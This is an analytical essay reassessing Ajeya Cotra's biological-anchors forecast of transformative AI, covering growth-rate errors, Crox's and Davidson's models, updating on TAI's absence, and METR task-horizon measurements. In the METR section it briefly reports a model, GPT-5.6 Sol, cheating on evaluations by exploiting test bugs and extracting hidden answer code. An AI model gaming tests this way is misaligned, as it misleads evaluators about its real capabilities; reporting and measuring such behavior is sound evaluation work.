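Cotra's report put the median date for TAI at about 2050, and many forecasters now think that is too late. The date depends on the compute requirement, which falls as algorithms improve, and on the largest training run a developer can afford, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. If 2050 is too late, either the requirement started too high or the gap between the two closed faster than Cotra assumed. Only the first would count against her ranges.

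Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave about a 46% chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050. So far, 2050 is late only compared with newer forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. However, an automated coder could arrive well before the economy starts doubling every two and a half years.

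### The growth explanation

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the main error was in the growth rates. He relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which replaces the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up the research that improves it.

Alexander and Crox give somewhat different figures for the yearly growth of effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms.

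| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | Measured, according to Alexander | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | Updated by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 4-fold to 5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 2.5-fold | About 12-fold |

(The first and third figures for physical compute are the totals divided by the algorithmic gain.)

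Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale in Alexander's figures, but only about half in Crox's, because Davidson also underestimated the growth of physical compute.

Cotra's own forecast of physical compute was accurate for 2025. Her spreadsheet put that year's most expensive run at $1 billion and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, or 4e26 FLOP, close to the 5e26 usually estimated for Grok 4. Her errors in spending and price canceled out, since Grok 4 probably cost about half what she forecast and got about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar. By 2025, her growth error was almost entirely in algorithms, as Alexander argues. For later years, she also assumed that physical compute would grow slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year, with spending doubling every two years and the price of compute halving every two and a half.

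Such an error had a large effect on the forecast because Cotra used single values for the growth rates, though she gave the requirement a distribution many orders of magnitude wide. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized this two years after the report, and Alexander agrees that it left the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

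### What Crox changed

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. That leaves out a large part of what Crox did, because he also cut the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

| Input | Davidson's value | Crox's value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of world output spent on chips | 19% | 19% |
| Yearly growth in the share of chips used for training | 55% | 150% |
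| The same, after investors "wake up" to AI's potential | 110% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the resources for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the resources for software research | 18% | 140% |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of those resources | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Training requirement with 2022 algorithms | 1e36 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |

The software rows reproduce threefold yearly progress. Growth of 140% multiplies research resources by 2.4 each year, and 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

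Davidson's original model predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy around 2040. Crox gets late 2034 when he changes only the growth inputs, 2032 when he changes only the requirement, and late 2028 when he changes both. His average across several scenarios is 2030. Correcting growth therefore moves the forecast five or six years earlier, but reaching 2030 also takes a lower requirement.

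*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model estimated training compute by the biological anchors method, which also produced Cotra's ranges. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson called his median requirement of 1e36 FLOP "pretty large".

Crox based his lower figure mainly on what AI could already do. He guesses that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that training them with 2022 algorithms would have taken about 1e27 FLOP. Davidson had estimated, partly from how animal behavior changes with brain size, that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Reaching 2.5% covers about 0.6 of those six orders of magnitude. Full automation would take the remaining 5.4, or roughly 2e32 FLOP in total.

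The 2.5% is weakly supported. Crox cites a test by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which two late-2024 models did as well on research engineering problems as human experts working for about four hours. He admits the share of automatable tasks is hard to estimate from data. If that share was 1% and the full gap is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises to 1e35.

Even so, the lower figure is consistent with Cotra's ranges. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is equivalent to about 2e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to her median of 3e33 for the genome anchor. The same conversion raises Davidson's 1e36 to about 1e37, far above her median for the medium horizon anchor. Crox's correction is therefore mostly an argument against Davidson's choice of a high value, and only weak evidence about Cotra's distribution as a whole.

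### Why an earlier date does not pick out a range

In its simplest form, the forecast is a single division:

**Years until affordable = log(R / C) / log(g)**

R is the 2020 requirement, C is the largest training run at the start, and g is the yearly growth of effective compute. Raising g and lowering R both bring the date forward. With C at 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and constant growth, Alexander's two growth rates give these dates for Cotra's medians:

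| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates are too early as forecasts because growth this fast cannot continue indefinitely. Crox expects physical compute to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which a single company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on each new generation.

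The medium horizon median and 10.7-fold growth give a forecast of 2031. So do 3.6-fold growth and a requirement of about 1.6e29 FLOP, which is more than five orders of magnitude below the medium horizon median and falls between the lifetime and short horizon medians. A reader who knows only the corrected date therefore can't tell which inputs produced it.

Measuring growth separately does not solve the problem, because the model calculates the date from an assumed requirement. Only the actual arrival of TAI would add information, and even that might not add much. Suppose TAI became affordable in 2031, after physical compute had grown 3.6-fold a year. The requirement would be about 2e31 FLOP, near the short horizon median, if algorithms had improved 1.6-fold a year, and about 1e40 FLOP, near the evolution median, if they had improved tenfold a year. MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress are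 higher than tenfold a year.

Fast growth also makes the choice of hypothesis matter less. The six dates span 23 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. This supports Alexander's remark that differences between horizon lengths matter little compared with errors in the growth rate, but it also makes a plausible date weak evidence for any particular range.

The same ranges can also produce much later dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Hadshar and the Institute put the group's median forecasts for chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model without changing her ranges. The model gave a 35% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100. Some of those inputs looked wrong by 2023, when Epoch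 AI's estimates already conflicted with the superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2024.

### What the critics reply

Critics of Alexander's defense object that he gives Cotra credit for the easier part of the problem. Anyone can extrapolate chip prices and training budgets from public records, but nobody had direct evidence of how much compute TAI would need. On this view, estimating that requirement was the hard part, and getting a reasonable date after correcting the growth rates is little evidence that Cotra did it well.

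The critics also doubt that combining six hypotheses makes the requirement more reliable. Averaging helps when the inputs are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not when they are guesses from a method with no connection to the truth. The critics take the evolution anchor, with its count of worms, as a sign that the report's method had no such connection. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. A forecast that keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the worms distorted the forecast, but it doesn't show that the central hypothesis is right, because a central estimate that was wrong by five orders of magnitude would be just as stable.

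Kokotajlo's experience with the model can support either side. He recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to the value he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030. So even in 2020, the framework could produce an early date without any of the data that Crox used.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and an early critic of the report, argues instead that if the same model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the inputs, people may be starting from an intuition and then looking for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found the cause of the change hard to establish. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Kokotajlo's 2030 forecast doesn't test the growth explanation, because he reconsidered every input rather than isolating the effect of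 growth.

Yudkowsky had also predicted that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this had not happened by early 2026. In his view, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 visibly changed the trend, but too little to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. His critics think it was the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since it let OpenAI release GPT-5 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander is probably right about the size of the effect. A one-time tenfold saving in compute equals about one year of growth at 10.7-fold, which can't explain a two-decade error in the forecast. But Alexander concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect TAI before the 2050s, on the grounds that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

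Later forecasts give the critics' case some support. Crox and the AI Futures team both still measure progress in effective compute, but they replaced the biological anchors with an estimate based mainly on observed capabilities. The AI Futures team sets the requirement for an automated coder from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

### Cotra's own revisions

In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three all lowered the requirement:

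- She lowered the bar for a transformative model. Automating most machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. A model for one field can be smaller, and it can probably learn from shorter tasks.
- She no longer thought the first such model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the short horizon hypothesis more likely. She had seen little evidence that this kind of learning was cheaper to train than she had assumed.
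- She added a separate anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. The short horizon median assumes 32 subjective seconds, so this anchor needs about 1/32 as much compute, or 3e29 FLOP.

Two other reasons concerned affordable compute. Cotra expected hardware and software to improve faster as investment rose and AI contributed to research. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed, which raised the starting point of her projection but not its growth rate. Her remaining reasons were that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla result was a reason for a later forecast, since it implied that a model of a given size needs more data.

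Cotra took ten years off her forecast largely by moving toward the lower end of her own ranges. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to new events. Alexander's explanation centers on a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress, which was not among Cotra's main reasons.

She later wrote that her forecasts were within a year or two of the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's, which implied a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than TAI. Her 2020 model had given only a 9% to 11% chance that a developer could even afford the compute for TAI by then.

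In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She defined this as the point when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. Within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the same blog, she called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". She had based the January forecasts on benchmark trends, company revenue and her own judgment of what AI could do, without estimating the training compute required.

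## Does the absence of transformative AI rule out the low ranges?

If a fairly small amount of compute were enough for TAI, somebody would probably have trained it by now. Cotra used this argument in 2020 to lower the probability of the smallest requirements. Developers have since done much larger training runs without producing TAI, which weakens the lifetime and short horizon hypotheses but doesn't rule them out. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, the weight on the lifetime hypothesis drops from 5% to about 2%, and the weight on the short horizon hypothesis drops from 20% to about 16%.

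### The cut Cotra made in 2020

AlphaStar's training run cost only about $1 million, and large companies could have spent far more if they had expected a profit. Cotra reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP, or a few orders of magnitude more, had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

Cotra called this an "efficient markets" argument. If the lifetime hypothesis were true, investors would have been badly mispricing AI companies and the inputs to AI research. AI would also have to jump directly from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions, and world economic growth from about 3% to about 30%. She granted that markets are sometimes wrong and that technology sometimes jumps, but she still expected that AI would already have been earning much more if TAI had been so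 cheap to train.

To quantify the argument, Cotra removed all the probability below 1e23 FLOP from each hypothesis and none above 1e27. Between those limits, the share she removed fell by 25 percentage points per order of magnitude, so she removed half at 1e25. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, the short horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5% each.

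Cotra set her weights after making this cut, so the 5% and 20% already include it. Without it, the lifetime hypothesis would have had a weight of about 7%. (She also describes the cut as almost a factor of two against that hypothesis, but a loss of 30% is only a factor of 1.4.)

She made the cut only once. In her forecast, better algorithms then lower the requirement every year, so the distributions again assign probability to amounts of compute that developers have already used. Anyone who uses them in a later year has to make the cut again.

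### Has transformative AI arrived?

A second cut makes sense only if TAI is still absent. By Cotra's definition, TAI would make the world economy double about every two and a half years, or grow about 32% a year. The United States is a good place to look for early signs of such growth because most of the leading developers are there.

Output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. Quarterly figures are noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6% for the third quarter, whereas Quartz (2026) reported 0.3% for the first quarter, revised down from 0.8%. Total output grew at an annualized rate of 1.0% in the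 first quarter.

AI accounts for little of even this modest growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the data center boom had added to the American economy. He found that construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. An economy growing 32% a year would add that much in about eight days.

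These gains come from spending on AI rather than from using it. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found small effects on productivity and the labor market. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

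Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity, but their differences are too small to matter here. In July 2026, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were no "AI miracle", and that in 2026 American firms were getting less out of the same workers and equipment. Furman, the more optimistic of the two, expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which is less than a tenth of what TAI in Cotra's sense would need.

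### Repeating the cut for 2025

The new cut removes all the probability below the compute used for the largest known run, Grok 4, which is equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP of 2020 compute at the central rate.

Setting the upper limit takes more judgment. In 2020, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at AlphaStar's price per FLOP. Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million, so $10 billion would have bought about 20 times Grok 4's compute, or 2.4e30 FLOP in 2020 terms. If the new cut fades out there, it spans 1.3 orders of magnitude above the largest run instead of Cotra's four.

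A narrower span also fits the changed circumstances. In 2020, companies could easily have afforded much larger runs but chose not to make them, which suggested that nobody expected them to be worth the money. By 2025, companies were buying chips as fast as they could. A run 20 times the size of Grok 4 would have occupied more than two million H100 chips for three months, several times what OpenAI owned at the start of that year, so the fact that nobody made one is weak evidence about whether it would have worked.

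Cotra's charts give no percentiles, so the shares kept in the table below are calculated from assumed bell curves. These are centered on her medians, with standard deviations of 4 OOM for lifetime, 3.5 for genome, 4.5 for the three neural network hypotheses and 6 for evolution. The lifetime curve is centered on 1e27, her median before the first cut. Her original cut would remove about 32% of this lifetime curve and 10% of the short horizon curve, close to the figures she reported.

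| Hypothesis | Weight in 2020 | Share kept (assumed) | Weight × share | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 36% | 1.8 | 2.1% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 68% | 13.6 | 16.1% |
| Genome | 10% | 87% | 8.7 | 10.3% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 87% | 26.1 | 30.9% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 97% | 14.6 | 17.2% |
| Evolution | 10% | 97% | 9.7 | 11.5% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | 10.0 | 11.8% |
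| Total | 100% | | 84.5 | 100% |

Dividing each product by 84.5 makes the weights add up to 100% again. The result doesn't depend much on the exact shares. Keeping only 20% of the lifetime weight, 75% of the short-horizon weight and all of the rest gives 1.1% for lifetime and 16.5% for short horizon. Using Cotra's four orders of magnitude for the fade gives about 1.6% and 14%.

The change is larger than the new weights suggest, because the cut also shifts the distributions upward. With these curves, the remaining part of the lifetime hypothesis has a median of about 4e31 FLOP, which is higher than the original short horizon median. The short horizon median rises to about 2e33 FLOP. The lifetime hypothesis keeps 2% of the weight, but mostly on requirements that would not have been considered low in 2020.

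The rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the shape of the curves:

| Rate of progress | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP | Lifetime | Short horizon | Genome and medium horizon | Long horizon and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights, no new cut | | 5% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| No adjustment | 5e26 | 4% | 19% | 41% | 37% |
| Slow, 1.6-fold a year | 5e27 | 3% | 18% | 41% | 38% |
| Central, 3-fold | 1.2e29 | 2% | 16% | 41% | 41% |
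| Fast, 10-fold | 5e31 | 1% | 12% | 39% | 47% |

The row without any adjustment suits a reader who thinks the savings measured on language models would not carry over to a transformative model. The fast row assumes the kind of quick algorithmic progress that leads some people to expect TAI soon. But faster progress since 2020 means that developers have in effect already tried more compute and ruled out more of the low ranges. Fast progress can still support an early date, because it also brings the remaining requirements within reach sooner.

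### How long would the effects take to appear?

All these calculations assume that a transformative model would be apparent by now. Cotra's forecast includes no delay, because she used the date when training became affordable as a proxy for the date of TAI, as she explained in her interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021). A model could also meet her definition even if most companies ignored it, because the definition supposes that many copies are at work.

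Carollo and colleagues found that most companies use AI little or not at all. In 冯's report, Furman sorts companies into three groups. Most have not adopted AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains. The rest are less productive for now, because they have hired people to experiment with AI and the experiments have not yet produced results. Economists call a fall in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve. Furman adds that companies use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

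Cotra's example allows for some delay, since a transformative model trained in 2020 would have doubled the economy by about 2024. By that standard, the economy would have to double by March 2027 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to count as transformative. It has grown by about a tenth since the release, at the usual 2% to 3% a year, and won't double in the next three months. For Grok 4, the deadline is July 2029, and growth would have to rise to almost 30% a year and stay there. That is very unlikely, but the productivity figures for 2026 can't rule it out.

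The cut weakens considerably with each year that effects take to appear. With physical compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, each year's largest run had about 15 times the 2020-equivalent compute of the previous year's. If effects take a year to appear, the cut must therefore start 1.2 orders of magnitude lower. A cut that starts and ends at GPT-4 leaves the lifetime hypothesis with a weight of about 4% and short horizon with about 19%, hardly different from Cotra's weights.

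The delay would probably be shorter for a transformative model than for the AI tools that companies now struggle to use. Companies already know how to employ remote workers, so they wouldn't need a team of specialists to find a use for Cotra's virtual worker. The slow adoption that Furman describes is therefore a sign that current models fall short of Cotra's definition.

### Private models and untried methods

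A developer might also train a transformative model and keep it private. In 2020, a company would have had no obvious reason to give up the enormous profits from releasing one. Developers now have safety reasons to hold a model back, and a model that only its developer uses might not show up in national statistics. This possibility is a serious problem for any cut based on the largest private runs of 2026, but it doesn't affect the cut at Grok 4, since xAI released that model in July 2025 and anyone could pay to use it.

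A harder objection is that Cotra's definition of the requirement allows researchers roughly two to five years to make their methods work, so a failure soon after the compute becomes available doesn't show that the compute is insufficient. Researchers have had almost four years to work with GPT-4's level of compute but less than a year and a half with Grok 4's.

Developers have also made few attempts above 1e26 FLOP. Of the dozens of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP by the middle of 2025, only Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly used more than 1e26, though GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 may have too. Suppose that 1e26 FLOP were enough for transformative AI and that each attempt had a 30% chance of finding a training method that worked. Four independent attempts would then have a 76% chance of at least one success. But developers copy one another's methods, and all four models learned to predict text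 before further training on tasks and feedback. If they amount to a single attempt, the chance of success was only 30%, and their failure is weak evidence that transformative AI requires more compute.

AlphaStar was an even weaker test, since it only played StarCraft and nobody in 2020 was trying to build a transformative model with that much compute. Cotra was therefore rather strict when she ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP. Ruling it out is much safer now, because developers have trained many general-purpose models above that level.

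A fairer cut for 2025 would remove all the probability below GPT-4's 2020-equivalent compute, which many developers have matched and had years to work with, and then a gradually shrinking share up to the $10 billion level. With the same bell curves and the central rate, this leaves the lifetime hypothesis with about 3% and short horizon with 17–18%. These estimates are better than the stricter cut's 2% and 16%, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement over the original weights.

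### Why the update can only favor higher ranges

The objections about delay, secrecy and untried methods can be combined into one number, e, the chance that TAI would still be absent even though developers had already used enough compute. If F is the share of a hypothesis's distribution below that amount of compute, then:

**Share kept = 1 − (1 − e) × F**

The hypothesis loses everything below the line if e is 0 and nothing if e is 1. When e is 0.5, the central case leaves the lifetime hypothesis with about 3.7% and the short horizon hypothesis with about 18%. The share kept is never larger than 1, so the absence of TAI never counts in favor of a low requirement. The lowest ranges lose the most because they have the largest F, and the higher ranges gain weight when the total is scaled back to 100%.

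The formula doesn't account for what the models can do. The only observation it uses is that TAI is absent, so it shifts the weights upward by the same amount whether the best model can barely hold a conversation or can do nine tenths of all remote jobs.

Each year without TAI shifts a little weight toward the higher ranges, but this does not make the method biased, because the arrival of TAI would have shifted much more weight toward the lower ones. The cut in the worked example removes about 15% of Cotra's total probability, which is the chance her distribution gave of TAI arriving by now. If it had arrived, the weight on the lifetime hypothesis would have risen from 5% to about 21%, and the weight on short horizon from 20% to about 41%.

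## Which hypotheses do recent capabilities favor?

TAI has not arrived, but Cotra's report also made claims about lesser abilities that can be checked sooner. The models of 2025 and 2026 do much harder work than the routine jobs she expected from short-horizon training. This favors the short horizon hypothesis over those with higher compute requirements. But these models still show poor judgment, and the best-known tests don't measure whether they can learn a job as a person does, so the medium horizon hypothesis remains a serious alternative.

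### Claims that readers could check early

Cotra wrote that if her framework was right, the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. GPT-3's size fits that ranking. Its 175 billion parameters performed about 1.8e12 FLOP per subjective second, assuming two FLOP per parameter per token and five tokens per subjective second. That is nearly twice her figure for a mouse's brain, but she assumed that a network needs about ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. On that assumption, GPT-3 is equivalent to about a sixth of a mouse's brain.

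The ranking is hard to assess because few tests suit both animals and language models. Bees can be tested on learning to recognize new kinds of images from a few examples. In a rough comparison on this task, machine learning models matched bees using about a thousandth of the compute, less than the framework implied they would need.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 2e12 parameters, a plausible size for the largest runs of 2025, is equivalent to about two mouse brains. Yet models that year could write software that would take a skilled programmer two hours. Perhaps brain size is a poor guide to programming ability, since mice are still far better than models at controlling a body. Or perhaps a transformative model needs less computation than a human brain, which would lower the compute estimates under all three neural network hypotheses.

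Cotra's claims about jobs are easier to check. Her list of work for short-horizon models included customer service, routine coding, personal assistance, research assistance and repetitive factory work such as gluing and folding. For coding, she proposed training a model to predict what programmers type, then rewarding it when its code runs, passes tests or pleases a reviewer. The model might write some of the tests itself.

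Developers later did something very similar, and their models can now easily do routine coding. The models also help with research in ways that go beyond her examples, which included finding citations and summarizing papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

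Cotra's claim about customer service is harder to assess because it was about what a large enough model could do with suitable training, while the number of calls companies have automated also depends on cost and trust. Progress in language models provides little evidence for or against her claim about factory work.

Cotra's remaining check was whether a model could learn a new video game as fast as a person. She counted the absence of such a model as evidence against the genome hypothesis. Training one would take about 3e23 FLOP if that hypothesis were right, and 2e25 FLOP with a network of ordinary design.

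GPT-4's training run matched the higher figure in 2023, and Grok 4's was 25 times as large, so a lack of compute can no longer explain why no such model exists. But Cotra's estimate assumed that the whole run would consist of practice at learning one new game after another. GPT-4 and Grok 4 learned mainly from text and from tasks with checkable answers, so they aren't a direct test of her claim.

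### How METR measures task length

Cotra noted in 2020 that most of GPT-3's successes were on tasks that would take a person less than a minute. METR, the evaluation organization where she now works, has since developed a measure called the task time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks that a program can score. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. With t as the human time and h as the 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

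**Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

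| Model | Release | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

The three figures from mid-2025 come from a LessWrong post by tdo in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a slightly higher value for o3, about 110 minutes. The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from The Information, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

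METR's paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal. This roughly matches the table, where horizons rose from GPT-5's 2.3 hours to a 40-hour week, about four doublings, in a little over a year.

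These doublings may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, statistically checked METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the gain between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 came in this easier range, but the later gains did not.

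The longest horizons are the least certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable. Results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

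Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

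### Month-long software projects

On some software projects, models can do far more than a simple reading of METR's measured time horizons would lead people to expect. AI agents have written a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) and converted a large game to a new platform, though the results were imperfect. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person many weeks or months.

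*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two larger trials. Each project would have taken 3 to 30 person-years. The agents appeared to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work, though their code was low-quality. A researcher spent one to two hours writing instructions and later had to remind the agents of their priorities, tell them to keep going and ask them to clean up their code.

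Redwood estimates that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. On such tasks, an agent can write a large set of tests and keep improving its program against them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood thinks the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

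Agents seem especially good at rewriting existing programs to make them, for example, faster or more secure. This is almost an ideal case for Redwood's explanation, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

However, these projects may not be single long tasks. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. She suggested that struggling with a hard mathematical conjecture for a year before a breakthrough might be a real year-long task.

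### Does a long task require a long training horizon?

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that METR's results have ruled out the hypothesis with a horizon of seconds. He reasons that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so TAI should already exist if that horizon were enough. He wrote in early 2026 that models were progressing through tasks that take hours toward those that take a full day.

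His argument conflates task time horizon with effective horizon length. Task time horizon measures what a finished model can do. Effective horizon length measures how much experience it takes to learn whether a change to the model helped, and therefore how much compute each training data point requires. A student can practice arithmetic on problems that take a minute and later do a calculation that takes all day, so the length of the calculation doesn't show that the practice problems were long.

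METR's results therefore can't rule out the short horizon hypothesis. They may even support it, if developers relied mainly on training with immediate feedback to produce models that can do week-long tasks. A direct test would require training a model of about 3e14 parameters with 2020 methods and roughly 1e31 FLOP. Nobody has come close to using that much physical compute.

Alexander's reading has some basis in Cotra's text. She noted that GPT-3's success on tasks of under a minute was consistent with its short effective horizon, which suggests she expected task length and effective horizon to be related. If they were closely related, models trained mostly on text would have stalled at short tasks. The length of tasks that models could complete did grow much faster once developers added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward for succeeding. So the question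 is how much this later training lengthens the effective horizon.

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to answer it, but Cotra's definition allows a rough calculation. She averages the horizon over all data points, so the effective horizon is the total subjective time spent in training divided by the number of data points. Suppose that pretraining provides one data point per subjective second, and that a share s of the training time goes to tasks that each last L seconds and earn one reward at the end. Then:

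**Effective horizon = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / L)**

| Share of training time on long tasks | Effective horizon with one-hour tasks | Effective horizon with 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds |
| 50% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 97 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 99.9% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

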